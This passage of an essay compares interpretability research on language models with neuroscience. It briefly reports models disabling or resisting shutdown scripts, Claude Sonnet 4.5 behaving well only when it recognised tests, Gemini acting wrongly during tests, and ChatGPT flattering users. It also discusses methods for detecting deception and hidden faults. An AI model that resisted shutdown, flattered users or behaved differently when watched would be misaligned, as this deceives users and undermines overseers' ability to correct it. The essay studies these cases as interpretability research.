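Nanda and colleagues found the rule by studying the network's weights and activity. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. In the simplest version, consecutive numbers are 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees apart, so 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2. These add up to 414.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

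The network doesn't store angles directly. It stores their cosines and sines, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 70 and 60 this gives (−0.73)(−0.98) − (−0.68)(−0.19), or about 0.59, which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. The right answer scores 1, but in the simplest version 18 scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish the two reliably.

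The network solves this by using several step sizes at once. Suppose it also uses a step 14 times as large, about 44.6 degrees. The scores are then

| Possible answer | Small step | Large step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.712 | 1.710 |
| 25 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.901 |

The large step separates 17 from 18 but puts 17 and 25 at almost the same point, because eight large steps come almost exactly to a full circle. The small step separates 17 from 25 better. Adding more step sizes makes the right answer stand out further.

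Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations. The network could no longer add when they removed the activity at the step sizes it used, but it did no worse when they removed the activity at other step sizes. They also found that the rotation circuit grew gradually during training, well before the network's answers to new sums suddenly improved.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add by taking the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle, instead of adding their angles. For 70 and 60, the halfway point is at 207.1 degrees. Doubling that gives 414.2 degrees, so its direction is enough to find the answer.

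This method works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. With the small step, 70 and 13 are about 182 degrees apart, so the halfway point is almost at the centre and its direction is hard to read. With the large step they are only 22 degrees apart, so the network can use the large step instead. Networks that use halfway points are less confident about pairs on opposite sides, which helped Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used both. In Marr's terms, the two methods are different algorithms for the same computation.

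Complete access led here to an explanation short enough to check by hand. But mathematicians already understood the task, which made it easier to recognise what the network had learned. Nobody has a theory like trigonometry for most of what a language model does.

### Tracing an answer through a language model

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity across many units that correspond to something a person can recognise. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. When researchers set the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

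In 2025 Anthropic published a way to draw how features lead to a particular answer, called an attribution graph. The researchers

1. train a substitute for part of each layer of the model, built from a large number of features of which only a few are active at a time,
2. run a prompt through the model and hold fixed which earlier words it draws on at each step,
3. add corrections for whatever the substitute gets wrong on that prompt,
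4. calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and
5. remove weak links and group similar features, so that a person can read the result.

They then check the graph by changing features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state on the way to the answer. It also used a shortcut at the same time, through a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

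Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is only a rough guide, because they judged the results themselves and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask. They added that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Because the method holds fixed which words the model draws on, it can't explain why the model draws on them. By definition, it also leaves the corrections in step 3 unexplained.

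Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied one ability in more depth in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, also from 2025. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with lines of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although it receives text in chunks rather than letter by letter. They found features that were each active for a certain range of counts, much as place cells are active in certain parts of a room. Together these features trace a curve in the model's activity, and position on the curve represents the count. The model has a similar curve for the line width, and some of its parts rotate one curve against the other so that the two align when the line is nearly full.

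This explanation covers more than one prompt and combines a short geometric description with interventions that change where the model ends a line. It resembles the explanation of the modular addition network, which used angles on a circle. But the requirements of both tasks are easy to state exactly, and it is harder to say what a model must keep track of to give good advice.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

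Researchers would like a program that finds the smallest circuit responsible for a behaviour. There are too many possible circuits to test them all, and the search for backup neurons has the same problem. Dhawan could remove the fly models' 604 types of connection one at a time, but testing every pair would take 182,106 experiments, and testing every combination would take about 10¹⁸².

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) proved that for many versions of the problem, no method can efficiently avoid most of these tests for every network. The proofs assume a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. Many versions stay hard even when researchers accept an approximate answer, or when the network has few layers.

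These worst-case results mean that any fast method will fail on some networks, but not necessarily on those that people have trained or that evolution has produced. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also hard in the worst case, yet delivery companies find good routes every day. Trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier, as the addition network did.

Adolfi and colleagues also found easier versions of the problem. For example, researchers may only want a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it can't do without. They can start with the whole network and remove units one by one until the behaviour fails, then put the last unit back. This tells them much less than finding the smallest circuit would, but it may be enough to suggest an experiment.

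The theorems don't show how often trained networks are difficult. Dhawan's search offers a little evidence, since it succeeded in half of the fly models. It added one cell type at a time, which is quick but can miss good combinations, so nobody knows whether the other models have no small circuit or the search missed one.

### Two explanations can pass the same test

Even a successful search may find several circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list and check every possible circuit. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could fit several interpretations, and different algorithms could pass the same causal tests.

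A made-up network shows how this can happen. Suppose a network should answer yes if exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on. It has four units, each with a value of 1 or 0:

- P is 1 if at least one switch is on.
- Q is 1 if both are on.
- R is 1 if only A is on.
- S is 1 if only B is on.

The network outputs yes if P − Q + R + S is more than ½. If a researcher removes R and S, the network still gives the right answer every time, so P and Q look like the circuit, and the explanation would be "at least one, but not both". If another researcher removes P and Q instead, the network is still always right, but the explanation would be "only A, or only B". Each researcher has found a working circuit, and the two circuits share no units.

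Both researchers are partly right, because the network has two circuits that each do the job. They would discover this if they compared results or kept looking for other circuits. A full list of the units and their connections would describe the network without ambiguity, but the data don't determine which short explanation should count as *the* explanation.

In other cases the choice may not matter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each lets them predict and control the network. This works as long as the explanations agree about the cases people care about. But the two explanations of the made-up network disagree about what happens if R and S fail and P gets stuck at 1, which anyone repairing the network would need to know.

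The circuit can also depend on how researchers define the behaviour. *ApproxBrain* (2026) applied the same search to a connectome-based model of fly walking, using two different criteria for success. The searches found largely different sets of neurons, and neither set contained the other. The term "the walking circuit" may therefore mean little unless researchers specify what counts as walking.

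### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) tested what researchers often assume, that if they know where a network stores something, they know where to change it. It applied causal tracing to language models that complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". This method scrambles the model's internal activity for "Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original activity in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to hold the fact.

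Hase and colleagues then edited the weights in different layers to change the model's answer. The layers that causal tracing identified were not reliably the best ones to edit. The researchers could change a fact by editing layers where tracing suggested the model didn't store it.

Tracing can show that information passes through one place in a network, but a change elsewhere along the path may alter the result equally well. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two layers, one of which doubles it and the other triples it, so the output is 6. An engineer can change the output to 12 by doubling the strength of either layer. Hase and colleagues' finding therefore counts against using tracing to choose where to edit, but not against the claim that the traced layers carry the fact.

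The result of an ablation can also depend on what replaces the missing part. Dhawan used a fast approximation to estimate the effect of ablating each connection in the fly models, then compared the estimates with the measured effects of replacing each connection's signal with its typical value. The rank correlation was 0.872 when the approximation assumed the same replacement, but 0.126 when it assumed that the signal dropped to zero. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about which connections matter most because one sets signals to zero and the other sets them to their typical values.

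### Do these results apply to brains?

The essay *Trading places*, in The Transmitter, argues that results like these should worry neuroscientists as much as machine-learning researchers. It cites the "complexity barriers" to finding circuits and evidence that people can change a network's output by editing weights outside the part they had identified. It also describes two illusions. An intervention can lead researchers to wrongly link a part of a network to a function, and a summary of activity in a few signals can fit the training data but fail on new data. According to the essay, neuroscientists keep using these tools largely because nobody has devised better ones.

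The argument is strongest against the hope that complete data will be enough to explain a brain. Researchers have complete access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their best method gave them satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neuroscientists with every measurement from a human brain would face a problem at least as hard. The worm evidence is consistent with this, since it shows that missing data are one obstacle, and language models show that explanation can still be difficult when no data are missing.

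The other results apply to brains to different degrees. Non-uniqueness applies most directly, because it concerns the logic of the test, not what the network is made of. If the only evidence for a circuit is that it is sufficient for a behaviour, another circuit might pass the same test, as backup neurons in many animals show.

The hardness theorems carry over less well to brains. They are proofs about the worst case, so the essay overstates them when it calls the barriers "insurmountable". Brains also have structure that might make the search easier. Their connections are sparse, and many neurons belong to types with similar properties, which is how Lappalainen and colleagues reduced more than a million unknown strengths to 734 parameters. But a search that takes thousands of ablations, which a computer can run quickly, is impossible in one mouse, so even a problem that is easy to solve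 for an artificial network might be infeasible in an animal.

The evidence from editing language models suggests that surgeons and drug developers who want to change a behaviour should not assume that the best place to intervene is where recordings or lesions locate it. Deep brain stimulation already suggests this, since stimulating the subthalamic nucleus can relieve Parkinson's symptoms although the dopamine cells that die are elsewhere. But brains learn and store information differently from language models, so how often localisation misleads people about the models is poor evidence of how often it misleads them about brains.

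The illusion about summaries is the easiest to guard against. If a few signals describe a monkey's brain activity during one task, researchers can test whether the same signals still describe it during another. Gao and Ganguli's argument about simple tasks is another reason to run this test.

Anyone who accepts the failures as evidence about brains should accept the successes too. The addition network shows that people can find a short, accurate account of what a trained network does when the task allows one. Systems neuroscientists have had similar success with the fly's compass, which also represents an angle. Neither case is a good guide to circuits that draw on thousands of unrelated facts, and researchers cannot yet tell in advance which kind of circuit they are studying.

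## Which aim should guide the study of large AI models?

A neuroscientist can spend years finding out whether a circuit has a short explanation. The staff of an AI company may have only weeks to study a new language model before deciding whether to release it, so they must choose which questions to answer first.

A fault in OpenAI's ChatGPT shows why the choice of aim matters. In April 2025, after an update, ChatGPT began to praise its users extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. According to *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, OpenAI had tested the update beforehand but discovered the problem only when users reported it. Goodfire says OpenAI's methods gave its developers little insight into what they were changing inside the model. A better test of the model's behaviour might also have caught the problem.

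### What each aim asks about flattery

Researchers first have to separate flattery from deserved praise. They could ask a model to mark the same essay out of 10 in two conversations, telling it in one that the user wrote the essay and in the other that a stranger did. If the model gives the essay 8 in the first conversation and 5 in the second, it has added 3 points of flattery.

To forecast flattery, researchers would predict this gap for situations they haven't tried, such as business plans, medical decisions or conversations that last for hours, then run the model to check. They wouldn't need to look inside the model, but their forecasts would have to be right for conversations unlike the ones they started from, much as a good model of V1 has to predict responses to new kinds of picture.

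The number of tests limits how well researchers can forecast rare failures. Suppose a team tests a model in 300 conversations and finds no severe flattery. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the team can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. If the model has 10 million conversations a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100,000 cases a day. The calculation assumes the test conversations are typical of real ones.

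To find an internal cause, researchers have to change something inside the model. They might work out the average difference, v, between its internal activity when it flatters and when it gives an honest mark, then subtract some of that difference while it reads a new essay:

new activity = old activity − αv

Here α sets how much they subtract. If the user's mark falls from 8 to 5 and the stranger's stays at 5, that is good evidence that v plays a part in the flattery. If both marks fall by 3 points, the researchers have only made the model mark more harshly.

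The first result would still have two possible explanations. The model may represent the essay as poor and praise it anyway, or the user's claim to have written it may change the model's assessment. Researchers could look for the assessment in the model's activity and alter that assessment to see whether the mark changes.

In ordinary language, the first explanation sounds like dishonesty and the second like bias. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, similarly argues that before researchers can use interpretability to detect deception, they need to know how a description of a model's intentions relates to a description of its mechanisms.

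A person can check an account of a model only if it is short enough to reason with and specific enough to be wrong. For example, the account might be that the model adds one point for each sign that the user wants approval, unless the user asks for criticism. A reader can then predict that a user who says they wrote an essay and worked hard on it will get two extra points, or none if they also ask for criticism.

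To test whether the account helps, researchers could give it to one group of people and a set of example conversations to another, then ask both groups to predict the model's marks for new essays. The account would satisfy this aim if its readers predicted the marks accurately and did better than the other group. They might still learn nothing from it about the model's parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are both causal and falsifiable.

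### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for looking for the internal causes of models' behaviour. He said developers can't reliably predict or rule out harmful behaviour because they train models without knowing how the results work. He thought talking to a model was an especially poor way to test for deceit, and compared it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted something like a brain scan that would be very likely to find lying, power-seeking and many other faults. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as doctors use MRI to follow a treatment.

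Amodei expected such a scan to exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027, but he feared that very powerful models would arrive first. His evidence included an exercise in which one team hid a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

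*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference, describes later work from that spring in which Anthropic found patterns of activity for joy, anger, calm and other emotions. Engineers can strengthen or weaken these patterns, and the neuroscientist suggests this could make a model less sycophantic. A "loving" pattern grew stronger just before the model replied, whatever emotion the user had expressed. This pattern may cause flattery, but the test with two essays would be needed to check, since weakening the pattern might only make the model colder towards everyone.

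In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied to Amodei that large models are complex systems, which scientists rarely explain from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for instance, don't follow every molecule in the air. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. A summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

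They add that the field has a poor record. Some of their examples are:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly determine a network's answer, barely changed when researchers in 2020 set some of the network's layers to random values.
- In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most excited one unit of a language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences.
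- In 2023 DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its model Chinchilla that performed one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about length, like Lillicrap and Kording's, is strong against a complete explanation of a model but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. Flattery, for example, could have a simple cause even in a model that is otherwise impossible to summarise. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an account that correctly predicts the marks for thousands of essays may be wrong about how the model responds to a user who is thinking of stopping their medication.

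*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that the field has produced nothing useful. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining a network's answers to find a better image classifier. This is good evidence that looking inside networks can help engineers, but not that it can reveal when a network is deceptive.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they prefer representation engineering, which starts with patterns across many units and strengthens or suppresses them. Subtracting v is one such intervention. They point out that a real MRI scan also shows activity in whole regions and cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron. Much of their disagreement with Amodei is therefore about the level at which to look for causes and whether many small findings will add up to a reliable scan.

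During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved away from trying to explain whole models. Its leader, Neel Nanda, whose earlier work explained how a small network adds, wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that progress on complete explanations had been disappointing. The team now tries the simplest methods first and judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal.

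Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into features. The team improved the autoencoders' technical scores, but in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he learned little from the first half of that year's work. The team learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind. Someone who already suspects flattery should therefore probably start with v, and use an autoencoder when nobody can identify the fault.

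Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told the model it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that the cause was ambiguity about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. By changing the prompt, they had found a cause that they could explain in one sentence.

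One critic of the new approach commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries by asking how useful they would be. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if methods have to beat simpler ones at a task, they will survive because they do well at it, even if nobody understands the model any better. Nanda's team replies that the task can itself test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting the result of an intervention. The team also wants part of the field to keep following its curiosity. The reply is good as long as researchers choose such tasks, but tasks that only require them to suppress a behaviour don't test whether they know its cause.

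The team has also continued to develop its older tools. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection that includes sparse autoencoders for Google DeepMind's Gemma models (Google DeepMind, 2025). In 2026 the team also looked for causes in training. Its paper *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example replies. The researchers don't extend the claim to other companies' models.

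Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting the bad examples, the easy remedy this suggested, often works surprisingly poorly. If flattery behaves like the traits the team studied, a company could know which stage of training produced it, remove every flattering reply from the examples and still end up with a model that flatters.

### Should neuroscience and AI interpretability become one field?

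Neuroscientists and AI researchers already share many methods. At a workshop at New York University in March 2023, Lindsay proposed merging the two fields, along with parts of psychology, linguistics and philosophy, into one called "neural systems understanding". The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* quotes her as saying that neuroscience, after more than a century, is "not delivering" and would benefit most from the merger.

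In a promising example from the article, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. When they disabled some of its units, it got worse at either faces or objects, but not both. They then trained a network to categorise food, expecting no such separation because nobody had found a food area in the visual cortex. The network developed one anyway, and other teams have since found areas specialised for food in the human brain. The network's structure correctly hinted at the brain's, but one success doesn't show how often such hints are wrong.

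In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026), a neuroscientist who studies language, proposes a more limited partnership in which researchers would treat a language model as biologists treat a mouse or a fruit fly. Nobody designed the model's mechanisms to test a theory of the brain, so researchers have to find out how it works before they can use it to learn about people.

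Toneva gives the example of a language model that had learned only from text but could predict activity in the auditory cortex, because words with more letters usually have more sounds. When her group disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict that activity. Toneva also proposes training models further on brain recordings from people listening to stories or watching films, which she calls "brain-tuning". She reports that brain-tuned models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories. But because the extra training rewards similarity to the brain, a better match is weak evidence that the model and the brain use the same mechanisms.

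The proposal to use LLMs as model organisms makes the most sense for language. Trott explains in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* that researchers put electrodes into rats because they aren't allowed to do so in people just for an experiment. But rats have no language, and no other animal could stand in for people in studying it.

AI safety researchers use "model organism" differently, to mean a model that someone has deliberately given a fault. *On Model Organisms* distinguishes studies of such models from studies of ordinary commercial models. A safety researcher might train a model to flatter so they can test ways of detecting flattery, whereas Toneva wants to learn about people.

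In March 2026 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a keynote by video at Cosyne, a computational and systems neuroscience conference in Lisbon, and asked neuroscientists for help. He asked the organisers not to post the talk on YouTube. The neuroscientist who described Anthropic's work on emotions was in the audience and used notes to reconstruct the talk in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*.

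According to this account, Olah told the audience that they had two to three years to influence what AI does to the world. He thought they could help because brains and language models both have neurons. He added that language models are easier to study than brains, so if people can't understand these models, they probably can't understand the brain either.

The attendee broadly agreed with both points but thought Olah had misjudged his audience. Ten years earlier, neuroscience had attracted both people who wanted to study any intelligent system and people who wanted to understand brains. Many of the first group have since moved into AI research. Those who stayed mostly want to understand animals, and the attendee would rather study the intelligence of worms than superhuman intelligence. A hostile question drew applause. This is one person's impression, but probably few of the conference's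 1,366 attendees had come to learn about chatbots.

Researchers can accept the objection and still share methods. A technique that gives false results on a language model may also give them on a mouse, so mouse researchers have reason to learn about such failures. But a merged field would have to choose what to study, and a complete explanation of flattery in a chatbot wouldn't help a worm researcher understand how worms find food.

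### What researchers can do with a model but not with a brain

A company's staff can make a thousand copies of a model, ask them all the same question, change one word or one part of the model in each, and be sure that no copy remembers an earlier test. An animal learns from each experiment, and surgeons can't try an operation on a copy of the patient. Since every copy of a model has the same weights, an explanation of one applies to them all, whereas an explanation of one patient's eye movements may not apply to other patients. But any fault is also in every copy, so it can affect millions of people at once.

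Researchers can also keep the old version of a model when they train a new one. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that compares a model before and after the training that made it misbehave, starting with the features whose activity changed most. After the April update, OpenAI could have asked what had changed between the two versions of ChatGPT, which is a much smaller question than how ChatGPT works.

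Outsiders can do less of this. Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that companies rarely share versions from the middle of training, and that people almost never get to compare several training runs of a large model. She said small chance events early in training can permanently change how a model turns out, so an explanation of one run may not hold for the next. Nanda's team at DeepMind also could not investigate another group's report that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after clear instructions, because the models' weights were not public.

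Models also change within months. Explaining how Chinchilla did one task took months, so a newer model may replace the one being studied before the explanation is ready. Methods that researchers can quickly reuse are therefore more useful than a detailed account of a single model. In 2026 Josh Engels and colleagues at DeepMind reported that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models. A company could run such a comparison on every update, then look for the causes of the differences that matter.

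Release decisions can't wait for a full explanation, and delay has drawbacks too. This favours forecasting as the first aim, because behavioural tests are quick and bear directly on what users will experience. It also favours searching for internal causes only where the tests leave an important doubt, and not requiring a complete account of the mechanism before release. Nanda has taken a similar view of partial knowledge. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarised it as hoping to detect 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Taken literally, that would miss the model's concepts almost a fifth of the time, so the plan depends on other safeguards.

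### When a forecast needs a cause

The clearest danger is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. On Anthropic's standard tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

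A forecast of the model's behaviour based on the original tests would have been badly wrong. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the model could have recognised those too. Another explanation, which Nanda's team considers but doubts, is that the subtracted pattern also contained something related to misbehaviour and that removing it caused the 8%. Because this remains possible, 8% is not a reliable estimate of what the model would do with real users.

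A company can't assume that every model behaves well when it recognises a test. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2026 that Gemini can take undesired actions even when it can tell it is being tested. Engineers would have to find out how recognising a test affects each model, rather than correct every forecast by the same amount.

Relying on a forecast is also risky when engineers plan to change the model. Suppose one model internally rates a user's business plan as poor but praises it anyway, while another rates it highly because the user wrote it. They flatter equally often, so a forecast made before retraining would be the same for both. If engineers then penalise obvious compliments, either model might stop giving them but still advise the user to invest, so the test would record less flattery although the harmful advice had not changed. DeepMind's team warns of the same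 problem with lie detectors, since one that catches only explicit admissions could score well but miss a careful liar.

A company needs more evidence when a wrong forecast could do more harm. If a model gives essays inflated marks, the company can restore the previous version, and most users will have lost little. If the model endorses a patient's wish to stop taking a drug, the patient may be harmed before the company can restore the old version. For medical advice, the company should know whether the model would still warn against a harmful decision if the user were upset or insistent. It should also test what produces the warning by changing the part of the model thought to be responsible. Until it has this evidence, it can release the model for other uses but not for medical decisions.

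Some decisions require an explanation that a person can check, however accurate a model's predictions are. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage assessments, which prevents them from using opaque models. Even if a lender proved that a model predicts defaults better than its staff do, a rejected applicant would still need to know which facts counted against them and whether those facts were true.
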